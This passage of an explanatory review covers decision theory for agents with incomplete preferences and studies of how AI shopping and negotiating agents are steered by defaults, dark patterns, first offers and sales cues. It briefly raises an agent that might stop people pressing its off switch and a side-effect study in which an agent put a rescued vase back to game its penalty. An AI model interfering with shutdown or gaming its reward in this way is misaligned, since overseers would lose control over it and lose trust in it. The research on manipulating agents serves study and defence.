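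| 25% / 75% | John gives up his; David does so with a one-third chance | 0% / 75% / 25% | 2.75 | 1.50 |

The fourth row shows why the simple contract doesn't always work. When they start with anchovy more often, David gives up too much. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by deciding at random whether each veto applies, with the odds set so that the chance of anchovy stays the same. In the last row, both gain again.

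The contract gives David and John a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that agents with incomplete preferences would tend to complete them in this way, which would undermine Thornley's proposal. They offered an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof. They also noted that it oddly has David and John ignore the future when they accept or refuse a pizza but plan for it when they sign the contract.

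They also assumed that David and John agree about which offers are coming. A pizzeria that wanted to sell more pepperoni could exploit this by convincing David that the first two rows applied when the next two really did. He would then sign the simple contract and end up with 2.25 instead of 2.50.

### Thornley's reply: plan the whole sequence

Thornley replied that the problem was the short-sighted veto, not the incomplete preferences, since David and John consider each offer as if it were the last. Thornley proposed that an agent should compare whole sequences of trades and rule out any sequence if another is at least as good on all of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. The agent could choose freely among the rest. He named this the Caprice Rule, after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson.

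In the holiday example, an agent that knows about the discount won't stay with A, because it could go through B to A+. It will take the discounted hotel or keep the cabin. It also won't go from A through B to A−, because it could have stayed with A. It therefore avoids both bad results without ranking the sea against the mountains.

Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which offers will follow. Thornley answered that they can use probabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the site will offer the discount to someone who books the cabin. Booking is then a gamble with equal chances of getting just the cabin or getting to choose between the cabin and A+. The agent should book if it prefers this gamble to A, but it may keep A if it can't rank the two.

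It is tempting to say that the agent should take the gamble anyway, because the result could be better than A and would never be worse. But if an agent always reasoned like this, its preferences would go round in a circle. It would prefer:

- the cabin to a coin toss between a dearer cabin and a cheaper hotel
- that coin toss to the hotel
- the hotel to a coin toss between a dearer hotel and a cheaper cabin
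- that second coin toss to the cabin

In each comparison, one side of the coin gives the agent a clear preference and the other gives it two options it doesn't rank. The circle of preferences would let Gustafsson's dean exploit the agent. Thornley's more permissive rule avoids this but lets the agent pass up some gambles that look attractive.

Thornley conceded a different weakness, which he called a serious limitation of his proposal. An agent usually has a reason to protect its preferences, since changing them would lead it to make choices it now dislikes. An agent that can't rank the sea against the mountains has no such reason to stay undecided, because it wouldn't mind either choice. Nothing in the Caprice Rule would stop it from letting someone else give it a preference between the two.

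### Petersen's theorem

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalized planning ahead as a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each decision, the agent removes every plan that is worse than another available plan, and any plan it considers exactly as good as a removed one. If several plans remain, it removes those that were less acceptable than the others at an earlier point. It may then choose any plan that is left.

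The second step protects an agent that has already moved from A to B. The agent can't rank B against A−, so the first step rules out neither option. But when the agent still had A, a plan to end up with A− was clearly bad, while one to end up with B was acceptable. The agent therefore keeps B.

Petersen's main theorem is that the agent's judgements stay consistent over time. A plan is acceptable at the start if and only if what remains of it is acceptable later. The agent can therefore never follow a plan that was worse than another available at the start.

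The theorem requires stable preferences with no cycles that contain a strict preference. When the future is uncertain, the agent must also have precise probabilities. The version in which the agent looks ahead further requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen removed this last condition with a version in which the agent works backwards from the final decision.

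Petersen argued that such planning doesn't complete the agent's preferences if the agent knows what may happen. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water may set off towards the hay. From then on, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay, because it could have picked the water.

Surprises can remove some of the agent's freedom. If it has given up A for B and then gets an unexpected offer of A−, it must keep B, even though it can't rank B against A−. Petersen proved a limit on this effect for cases without chance events. If options fall into separate groups, with every pair ranked inside a group and none ranked across groups, the agent can always choose freely among the groups' best options.

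That condition suits Thornley's agent, which never ranks a long run against a short one. It fits ordinary shopping less well. The couple's agent can't rank the hotel against the cabin when the price difference is $20, but if the hotel cost $5,000 more, both partners would probably choose the cabin. So the two holidays don't form separate groups, and the proof doesn't cover them.

Wentworth raised a more basic objection, that once an agent has picked a plan and stuck to it, it acts as if it had a complete ranking. An agent that happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses the off switch might then stop people from pressing it. Petersen answered that the agent's preferences at the start are what matter, because an agent that doesn't mind which plan it picks has no reason to use resources to influence the switch. He relied on other parts of Thornley's proposal to prevent interference later.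 They didn't settle the matter in their exchange.

A seller cares more about what the agent does than about which other plans it would have accepted. An agent that has committed to the mountains is hard to steer towards the sea, so a seller would want to reach it before it commits.

### When the seller controls what the agent knows

The planning rules assume that the agent knows which offers may follow, or at least has probabilities for them. In practice, the seller may supply much of that information. The table shows what can happen to an agent that has the hotel and is offered the cabin. Under the first rule, the agent trades freely between unranked options, considering one offer at a time.

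| Rule | The hotel will later cost $20 more | A $20 discount will follow, and the site says so | A $20 discount will follow, but the site hides it | The site falsely promises a discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade freely | May pay $20 more | May miss the discount | May miss the discount | May end up with the cabin |
| Inertia rule | Keeps the hotel | Misses the discount | Misses the discount | Keeps the hotel |
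| Thornley's or Petersen's rule | Keeps the hotel or takes the cabin | Takes the discount or the cabin | May miss the discount | Ends up with the cabin |

In the last column, the planning agent goes to the cabin because it expects to reach the discounted hotel from there. The site has steered the agent but not exploited it, because the agent can't rank the cabin below the hotel. The site could do more damage with a bolder lie, such as promising a $40 refund next week for a $20 deposit on the existing booking. An agent that judges the whole sequence would pay the deposit and lose the couple $20, but an agent that follows the inertia rule would refuse because the payment itself would leave them worse off at first.

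The inertia rule is therefore safer when the seller might lie, and the planning rules are better when the seller keeps its promises. A designer could combine them by letting the agent plan only around binding offers.

Hidden offers are harder to deal with. Petersen fairly noted that an agent with complete preferences can also miss a better offer it doesn't know about. For example, an agent that slightly preferred the hotel to the cabin would miss the hidden discount too.

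Sellers can also affect whether inertia applies. In one version of Bewley's theory, it applies only to offers the agent didn't foresee. A foreseen offer is part of the original plan, and the agent may choose any plan that isn't clearly worse than another. A site that announces the cabin before the couple book anything therefore has a better chance of selling it than one that mentions it afterwards.

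Ignoring possible offers can be expensive. In one of Bewley's examples, a person will earn either 3 or 5 units of income in a later period and can borrow against it now. They think the chance of the lower income is between one in six and one in three. If they don't consider insurance, one reasonable plan is to borrow 2 units. An insurer then unexpectedly offers them 2 units if their income is low in return for 1 if it is high. They refuse because the insurance would leave them slightly worse off if the chance of a low income is only one in six.

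If they had allowed for the insurer from the start, they could have borrowed a little more and planned to buy a little insurance if someone offered it. Bewley showed that this plan would have been better at every probability they considered possible, however unlikely the offer. The insurer loses a sale too, so it has good reason to announce its plans early.

### Penalties for changing the world

Some AI researchers build caution into an agent by subtracting a penalty for the changes it causes from its reward. The designer has to choose a baseline for measuring those changes, such as the state of the world when the agent started or the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.

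The choice of baseline can affect an agent as much as a default affects a person. Suppose an agent manages a user's accounts, and a free trial is about to become a $10 subscription that the user doesn't want. The agent loses one point for each dollar the user spends and 15 points for any change from the baseline.

| Baseline | Let the trial renew | Cancel | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
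| Starting state, with no subscription | −10 − 15 = −25 | 0 | Cancels |
| Inaction, which lets the trial renew | −10 | −15 | Lets it renew |

With the inaction baseline, what counts as a change depends on the seller's contract. If the trial had ended automatically, inaction would have cost the user nothing, and the agent would have left the trial alone.

Measuring from the starting state causes a different problem, because the agent also tries to undo changes that other people make. If the user deliberately subscribes to a newspaper, the agent has a reason to cancel the subscription. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, studied this interference in simple simulated worlds and also found a problem with the inaction baseline. An agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke, then put the vase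 back so that the world would look as if the agent had done nothing.

One proposal was to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The agent then has no reason to put the vase back, because it has already rescued it. This doesn't help with the free trial, because letting the trial renew still counts as doing nothing. A designer could instead define the baseline as a world in which the user makes only payments they have approved, so that a seller couldn't change it by rewriting the contract.

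## How AI agents respond to defaults and dark patterns, 2025 to 2026

Designers can give an agent a rule to keep the status quo, but agents built on language models often keep pre-selected options without one. If such an agent leaves a box ticked while shopping for someone, the seller has influenced that customer's purchase even though the customer never saw the page.

### A game with a default basket

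*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested eight models on a game that other researchers had designed for people. The player picks one of several baskets of prizes. They know how many points each kind of prize is worth, but must spend 2 points to learn how many prizes of one kind a basket holds. In half the games, the player can accept a default basket at the start, which is always the one with the most prizes in total.

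Suppose prize A is worth 19 points and prize B is worth 11. The default basket has three As and nine Bs, a total of 12 prizes worth 156 points. Another basket has eight As and two Bs, which is only ten prizes, but they are worth 174 points. A player who accepts the default therefore gets 18 fewer points. When the prizes are worth similar amounts, though, the default is usually the best basket.

| Player | Chose the default basket when offered it | Average points, no default | Average points, with default |
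|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 161 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 163 | 180 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 143 | 180 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 148 | 180 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 159 | 180 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% | 147 | 179 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 151 | 177 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 90% | 163 | 178 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 90% | 160 | 176 |

Without a default, people chose the same basket 51% of the time. Most of the models responded more strongly to defaults than people did, but this did not hurt their scores. A player who accepted every default without looking would score close to the maximum of about 184 points.

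The models also followed advice that was worth much less. In another version, the game suggested a random basket before the player chose and revealed one of its numbers for free. People took 37% of these suggestions, while the models took 62% to 99%. People still earned 172 points on average, but none of the models earned more than 159. Without suggestions, GPT-4o had earned 171, as much as people. A shop that sets defaults for its own profit probably resembles this version more than the one with the helpful default.

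In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) extended the test to 14 models. The stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted the default about as often as people. This depended on how much reasoning the models did. GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time at the minimal reasoning setting, but at the medium setting it did so less often than people. In these games, the low setting cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimal one, and the medium setting over 100 times as much. Someone who uses an agent for thousands of small purchases therefore has a reason to choose the cheapest setting, where the agent is also easiest to steer.

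### Does wording matter more than the model?

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, measured the pull of a default more directly. Instead of counting answers, they used the probability that a model assigned to each possible answer:

net pull = probability of a number when it is pre-filled − its probability with no default

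If a model would choose 18 with a probability of 20%, and pre-filling 18 raises this to 90%, the net pull is 0.70.

The experiment used two games for groups of four. In the extraction game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, and the more the group takes, the less each token is worth. In the contribution game, each player gives between 0 and 30 tokens to a project that needs 60, and everyone loses what they gave if the group falls short. The seven models were GPT-5.1, three sizes of GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning switched off in the GPT models.

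Every version of the default stated the pre-filled number and then added one of four sentences. The last column shows how one model responded when the extraction game pre-filled 26, a number that doesn't fit any sensible strategy.

| Sentence after the pre-filled number | Net pull, extraction | Net pull, contribution | Qwen3.5-9B's probability of taking 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 | 27% |
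| "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 | 90% |
| "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0% |
| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 | 90% |

Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than the model, but their averages only partly support this. In the extraction game, the averages for the strongest and weakest wordings differ by 0.29, while results under any one wording vary across models and numbers with a standard deviation of about 0.4. GPT-5.1 gave 26 a probability of at least 92% under all four wordings. In the contribution game, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 hardly responded to any of the wordings.

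The results show that a test with a single wording can't establish that a model resists defaults. A website can also easily change a sentence, so it could try several wordings on visiting agents and keep whichever works best.

The default had a stronger pull when it differed from the model's usual choice. In the extraction game under the first wording, the pull averaged 0.58 when the two differed and 0.25 when they matched. Part of the difference arises because a number that already has an 80% probability of being chosen can gain at most 20 percentage points. But the pattern also resembles the 1988 finding that unpopular options gain most from being the status quo.

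### Agents on deceptive web pages

In these games, the default appears in a short text that the model can hardly overlook, but on a web page an agent must also find the pre-ticked box. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) includes 600 web tasks built with dark patterns and another 100 copied from real sites. In one task, the user asks for a bouquet and the page has already selected premium shipping. The user can always get what they asked for without the extra.

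The dark patterns in the 600 built tasks worked on agents using GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 60% to 79% of the time, and on people 31% of the time. Without the dark patterns, the agents completed almost every task and never did what the patterns were meant to cause. Cuvin and colleagues had made the built tasks harder based on how an agent responded to them, which may have raised these rates. But the rates were similar on the copied pages, at 55% to 71% for agents and 33% for people.

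Agents and people were closest on "sneaking", which includes hidden fees and pre-selected extras. It worked on people 55% of the time and on the agents 50% to 86% of the time. Obstruction, which makes it harder for users to do what they want, worked on people 44% of the time and on agents at least 86% of the time, even though agents don't get bored or annoyed by extra pages.

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, found a lower rate, with a single dark pattern working 41% of the time. They tested six agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on pages that, for example, added a warranty to the basket. The agents that were best at completing tasks were also the most vulnerable, perhaps partly because a weak agent may not reach the checkout.

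### Do newer models resist better?

Cuvin and colleagues report that larger models and more reasoning made agents more susceptible. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with newer models. They built simulated marketplaces in which exactly one product best met the user's request, and counted how often the agent bought it. The marketplaces used eight methods to favor other products but never gave false information.

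With all eight methods switched on in Li and colleagues' general-retail marketplace, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the small, medium and full-sized versions of GPT-5 never bought the best product. With low reasoning, GPT-5.5 bought it 12% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%. With high reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol bought it 90% of the time. These results may conflict less with *DECEPTICON* than they seem to, because the newest OpenAI model in that study was GPT-5, and the improvement began with later models.

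Defaults affected purchases much less than the order and placement of products did. When Li and colleagues used only pre-selected extras and bundles, GPT-5.6 Sol with low reasoning bought the best product in 54 of 60 attempts, compared with all 60 in a neutral marketplace.

A default can still have a large effect on a newer model. In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and two open models on screens that ask for permissions, such as access to photos or a location. The agent could grant only what the task needed, grant more, or refuse. The table shows how often it granted exactly what the task needed, with and without an instruction to work out the minimum access needed and check its choice.

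| Pre-selected option | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna, told to check | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-9B, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 100% | 72% | 82% |
| Only what the task needs | 100% | 96% | 100% | 90% |
| More than the task needs | 46% | 100% | 12% | 38% |
| Refusal | 90% | 100% | 52% | 68% |

GPT-6 Luna completed the user's task in every unchecked run, so a user who looked only at the result would see nothing wrong. If the user would rather not share the extra data, the app's owner has exploited them while giving up almost nothing.

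Each figure comes from five scenarios with ten layouts each. In two other scenarios, which asked for two permissions at once, pre-selecting too much access lowered GPT-6 Luna's score only from 100% to 90%. GPT-5.6 Luna was the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models that Li and colleagues compared, so GPT-6 Luna may not represent the strongest models of its generation. These results show that some agents released in 2026 still follow harmful defaults, but they don't establish how often the best agents do so.

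### Why do agents keep the default?

Agents probably accept defaults partly because they concentrate on finishing their tasks. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents on 16 dark patterns and examined the reasons they gave for their actions. On a page with a pre-ticked box for sharing information, agents using GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 all left it ticked. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 had noticed the box, since they mentioned it in their reasoning. One wrote that the box was already ticked and needed no action.

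GPT-6 Luna's results fit this explanation. The agent usually changed a pre-selected refusal, which blocks the task, but more than half the time it left excessive access in place, which doesn't block anything. The explanation fits Qwen3.5-9B less well, since that agent often kept the refusal and completed only 58% of those tasks.

Models may also treat a default as advice or an instruction. Cherep and colleagues (2025) suggested that training models to please users might make them too ready to agree. But the phrase "The system suggests" had no consistent effect on the models Montero-Porras and colleagues tested. Compared with the first wording in the table, it strengthened the default's effect in the extraction game and weakened it in the contribution game.

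Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so they could have acquired people's biases by imitation. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because several models took the default basket more often than people did. Cherep and colleagues also showed the models 12 games that people had played. Some models then searched the baskets more like people do, but remained sensitive to defaults and suggestions. Models can also learn better habits by imitation. Li and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on examples of careful shopping by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same checking tools, the trained version made the best purchase 23% of the time, compared with 4% for the original.

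A model's own earlier answer can also act as a status quo. Kumaran and colleagues reported in 2025 that models changed their minds less often when they could see their first answer, but that this effect disappeared when the answer was attributed to another model. The basket game gives some similar evidence. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 64% of the random suggestions made before it had chosen a basket, but only 13% of those made afterwards. People accepted 35% and 25%. The pattern doesn't hold for every model, since some others accepted up to 77% of the late suggestions. A seller dealing with a model like GPT-5 would do better to make its suggestion early.

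None of these experiments measured whether a model gives losses more weight than gains, so they don't establish an endowment effect, although the behavior resembles one. A model can keep a default without having a reference point, either because it treats the default as advice or because changing it isn't part of the task.

### Warnings, checks and supervision

Warnings give agents only limited protection against dark patterns. Ersoy and colleagues gave agents increasingly specific warnings, but even step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular dark pattern reduced its success by only about 32% on average. Cuvin and colleagues found that both warnings and separate models that checked for manipulation worked inconsistently.

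Giving the agent a procedure seems to work better. Li and colleagues had agents write down the user's requirements before browsing, and gave them a tool to check, before paying, that they had searched widely enough and settled every important fact. With this procedure, GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model than Sol, made the best purchase 67% of the time, up from 12%. The same advice given only as a prompt raised the rate to 30%, although the agent took almost as many steps as with the full procedure. The full procedure took 2.6 times as long as ordinary browsing.

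Wang and colleagues tried a different check, in which the agent listed the permission options as text and a second copy of the model judged them without seeing the screen. With this check, all three models chose correctly at least 98% of the time when the page pre-selected too much access. But it often prevented Qwen3.5-9B from finishing tasks that needed two permissions.

Human supervision also helps against some dark patterns. Tang and colleagues had 22 people do some tasks themselves and supervise OpenAI's Operator agent on others, by watching recordings that they could stop. Supervisors avoided the harmful default 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. With supervision, avoidance rose for ten of the 16 dark patterns, stayed the same for four and fell for two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, and stopping the agent counted as avoiding the pattern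 even if the supervisor hadn't noticed it.

The 80% is partly due to Operator pausing at the pre-ticked box to ask for confirmation. Supervisors tended to watch only what the agent was doing, and reported noticing fewer dark patterns than people who worked alone. Supervision may therefore work best when the agent asks about each default that would cost the user money or reveal their data, although an agent that asks about every box saves its user little time.

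## First offers, framing and sales cues aimed at AI negotiators and shoppers, 2025 to 2026

An agent that unticks every harmful box can still overpay if it gives too much weight to a seller's first price or sales text. Sellers can use either against an agent even if they don't control any defaults.

### Opening high against a language model

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models bargain over 161 items from online classified ads. In some negotiations they told the seller to start above its target price, without naming a figure. In others they also warned the buyer about this tactic. The table converts their average results into final prices for an item with a seller's target of $200 and a buyer's target of $100.

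| Model on both sides | No instruction | Seller told to open high | Seller told to open high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $173 | $199 | $194 |
| GPT-4 | $156 | $194 | $185 |
| Llama 3 | $141 | $185 | $171 |
| Qwen2.5 | $169 | $197 | $183 |

Opening high raised the price by $26 to $44. Some of this increase may have come from how the sellers bargained afterward, since a model told to open high may also make smaller concessions. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) better isolated the effect of the first offer by setting a camera seller's opening price at either $550 or $520. With three older Gemini models as buyers, the average final prices differed by $5 to $15, or 18% to 49% of the $30 difference between the openings, compared with 41% for the estate agents in Tucson.

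After each negotiation, Takenami and colleagues gave the models a satisfaction survey designed for people. GPT-4o and Llama 3 buyers gave slightly higher scores when the seller had opened high, although they had paid more. The researchers suggest that these buyers saw the seller's concession as a success, but one of their own examples doesn't fit this well. In a negotiation over an apartment, the buyer got the price down from $2,550 to $2,150 in the ordinary version and from $2,750 to $2,450 when the seller opened high. The buyer was more satisfied with the process in the second version, even though the reduction was smaller. A user who asks such an agent whether it got a good deal may therefore get a misleading answer.

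Warnings worked better on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. Without a warning, QwQ, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5, paid about $18 more when the seller opened high, compared with $29 more for Qwen2.5. With a warning, QwQ paid nothing extra. OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4o without a warning, but a warning halved o1's loss.

### Does it pay to open first?

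When Oh and colleagues let the buyer name the first price, two of the three models paid $10 to $20 less than when the seller opened at $520, and the third paid $10 more.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 2,160 negotiations between a supplier and a buyer. The two sides bargained over a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The correlation between the first payment offered and the final one was 0.86 when the buyer opened and 0.38 when the supplier did.

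Buyers' apparently much stronger anchoring comes mostly from pooling buyers with high and low demand. High-demand buyers opened by asking for about 78 units and low-demand buyers for about 42, so the opening offer predicted the size of the final contract because both depended on demand. Among high-demand buyers alone, the correlation between opening offer and contract size was 0.69 when the buyer opened and 0.73 when the seller did. Among low-demand buyers, the figures were 0.63 and 0.48. Opening first also hardly affected the division of the gains, with buyers getting 54.1% when they opened and 52.8% when they didn't.

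The size of a model's first offer may matter more. Gemini 3 Pro's first offers would have given it 82% to 92% of the gains. In negotiations with GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, it got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max, which tended to make passive counter-offers, got only 27% as a seller. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that bold first offers caused the better results.

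### An agent that learned to open low

An agent can discover aggressive first offers without anyone teaching it the tactic. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mid-sized Qwen3 model to buy products from another copy of the same model. When a deal was possible within the buyer's budget, its reward was:

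(budget − price) ÷ (budget − seller's cost)

A failed negotiation scored 0, and an offer above the budget scored −1. The reward didn't depend on the opening offer, but the buyer soon began to open much lower, and its offers became so low that many negotiations failed. It then raised them a little and made more deals. Later it lowered them again, but by then it argued well enough to reach agreement about 90% of the time.

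In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a product listed at $70. The untrained model opened at $50 and quickly raised its offer to $56. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25 and bought the product for $30. Across the test products, the trained buyer captured 84% of the available gain in the deals it made, compared with 24% before training and 44% for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning.

Part of this skill was specific to the seller the buyer had trained against. The trained buyer's average reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41 when GPT-5.4 was the seller, though GPT-5.4 earned only 0.18 as the buyer in the same test. The trained buyer also made fewer deals, 75% compared with 91%. When Liu and colleagues told the original seller to refuse nearly every offer, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.12. A seller that refuses most offers can therefore resist a low opening offer, but it risks losing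 the sale.

### Markets where the first proposal wins

An agent shopping among many sellers may accept the first proposal before it has seen another. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents contacted restaurants or building contractors, received proposals and paid for one. Every model tested chose the first proposal most often, between 60% and 100% of the time, and in most cases the models almost never chose the third. The bias was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

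Suppose three restaurants each earn $4 on a $10 order, and agents choose the first proposal 80% of the time, the second 15% and the third 5%. Out of every 100 orders, the restaurant that replies first gets 75 more than the one that replies third, and earns $300 more. A slow restaurant would gain little by cutting its price to $8, because most agents would already have paid someone else. Restaurants would therefore spend money on faster replies instead of lower prices or better food.

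Taking the first proposal can be sensible when the others are unlikely to be better, and these percentages don't measure how much extra an agent would pay a fast seller. But when the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains in this market fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect this happened because agents accepted early proposals from unsuitable businesses.

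A marketplace could reduce the advantage of speed by holding proposals for a few seconds and showing them together. This would probably help some models, because GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in a list of search results.

A model that resists sales talk can still be biased toward the first offer it receives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by fake awards, invented reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, yet in some tests it accepted the first proposal every time. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were vulnerable to both sales talk and first-offer bias.

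### What a sales phrase is worth

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures how strong a sales cue is by raising the price of the product with the cue until the agent chooses it only half the time. The extra price is called the cue's price equivalent. If an agent is equally likely to choose $100 headphones or identical $113 headphones with a bestseller claim, the claim has a price equivalent of 13%. Counting how often the agent chooses the product with the cue can hide the cue's strength, because that rate can't go above 100%.

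The experiment included 113,472 trials with seven models, using headphones and coffee machines as the products. Each product appeared first in half the trials and carried the cue in half. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time for each of six cues, but the price difference equivalent to each cue ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

The table gives results for headphones. It includes only models that almost never chose the more expensive of two identical products.

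| Wording | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

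The first four cues carry information, if they are true. A careful shopper might pay more for headphones that experts recommend, so a high price equivalent doesn't by itself show a mistake. GPT-4o also responded to the information's relevance. On a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts had a price equivalent of only 1.9%, compared with 21.6% for one from suitable experts.

The last row comes closer to pure framing because the two product descriptions state the same fact in different words, though a shopper might still take the mention of returns as a hint of trouble. If that wording leads an agent to pay $120 instead of $100, its user gets nothing for the extra $20. Stating a fact as a percentage instead of a fraction, however, had no effect on GPT-4o.

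When prices were equal, AI shoppers chose the option with the keep-or-return wording 72% of the time and the option with the stock warning 95% of the time. An audit that counted only choices would therefore have ranked the two cues in the wrong order.

Price equivalents are hard to interpret for models whose choices depend little on price. Amazon's Nova Micro favoured headphones with some of these cues even when they cost more than twice as much. But when two products were identical and one cost 10% more, it chose the more expensive one 44% of the time. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because each category had only six pairs of products and rephrasing the task changed some results by up to eight percentage points.

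Buecheler and colleagues describe similar evidence from ABxLab, a test environment in which researchers varied prices, ratings, product order and persuasive text. These changes shifted agents' choices by large and predictable amounts.

### Do these agents have reference points?

Most of these results can be explained without a reference point. An agent can favour the first proposal because it stops looking. The keep-or-return wording puts a more or less attractive phrase beside the product, but it doesn't change what the buyer owns or expects to pay.

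A high opening price could give the buyer a reference point for measuring a saving, but like a high list price, it may only make the item seem more valuable.

A better test would check whether agents weigh losses more heavily than gains. Researchers could tell agents that a pair of headphones normally costs $80, $100 or $120, and then offer it to all of them at $100. With η = 1 and λ = 3, an agent that counts gains and losses only in the price would get 60 less utility from buying if the normal price were $80 rather than $100, and 20 more if it were $120. A normal price of $80 should therefore discourage purchases more than one of $120 encourages them. An agent that used the normal price only as a clue to quality would have no particular reason to respond this unevenly.

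*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites earlier work that found loss aversion in language models, with strength varying by model. That work studied decisions under uncertainty, so it doesn't establish that a seller can set the reference point from which a model measures losses.

A seller may not need to know the cause. Reusens and colleagues also cite early evidence that AI agents' choices are more alike than people's. If so, a phrase that works on one user's agent is likely to work on many others, whereas a seller dealing with people has to find the customers who respond to it.

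### When platforms and sellers both learn

Sellers write the product descriptions, but the platform decides which product an agent sees first. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform and six sellers that learned by trial and error to profit from a biased buying agent. The sellers could embellish their descriptions and bid for a prominent position, and the platform could rank products by quality, bids or both. The sellers and the platform did not communicate.

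| Who learned | Change in consumers' gains |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

When only the sellers learned, the platform ranked products by quality. Better products had higher profit margins, so their sellers could spend more on persuasive descriptions, which steered the agent towards good products. When the platform learned too, it gave more weight to bids, so sellers of poor products could buy the top position and use their descriptions to win the sale.

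In further simulations with fixed ranking rules, the sellers' learning hurt consumers only when bids alone decided the ranking. Giving quality a one-third weight was enough to prevent this. If real markets behave the same way, a regulator could limit the sellers' part of the harm by requiring platforms to give quality some weight.

In Affonso's simulation, position bias alone reduced consumers' gains by 29.4%. That result is uncertain because the buying agent was a formula, not a language model. Affonso based the strength of the bias on a benchmark in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time. But the three models that chose almost evenly in Microsoft's market suggest a much weaker effect. Buecheler and colleagues also found that the first position was worth at most 3.2% of the price with models that responded to price, but 14% with GPT-4o mini. An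 agent could reduce the platform's influence by shuffling the products before comparing them.

### Checks outside the conversation

A separate program can stop an agent from accepting a deal that breaks its instructions. Liang and Xu told their models to reject any contract that would lose money, but the weakest group reached losing contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for the weaker models. Training can also help. Liu and colleagues' buyer exceeded its budget in 10% of tests before training and in 0.1% afterwards.

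But a spending limit gives little protection against a high first offer. If the user's limit is $200, the GPT-4o buyer that pays $199 instead of $173 passes the check. For a standard product, the program could also compare the agreed price with what other shops charge. The seller can't change those prices by making a higher first offer.
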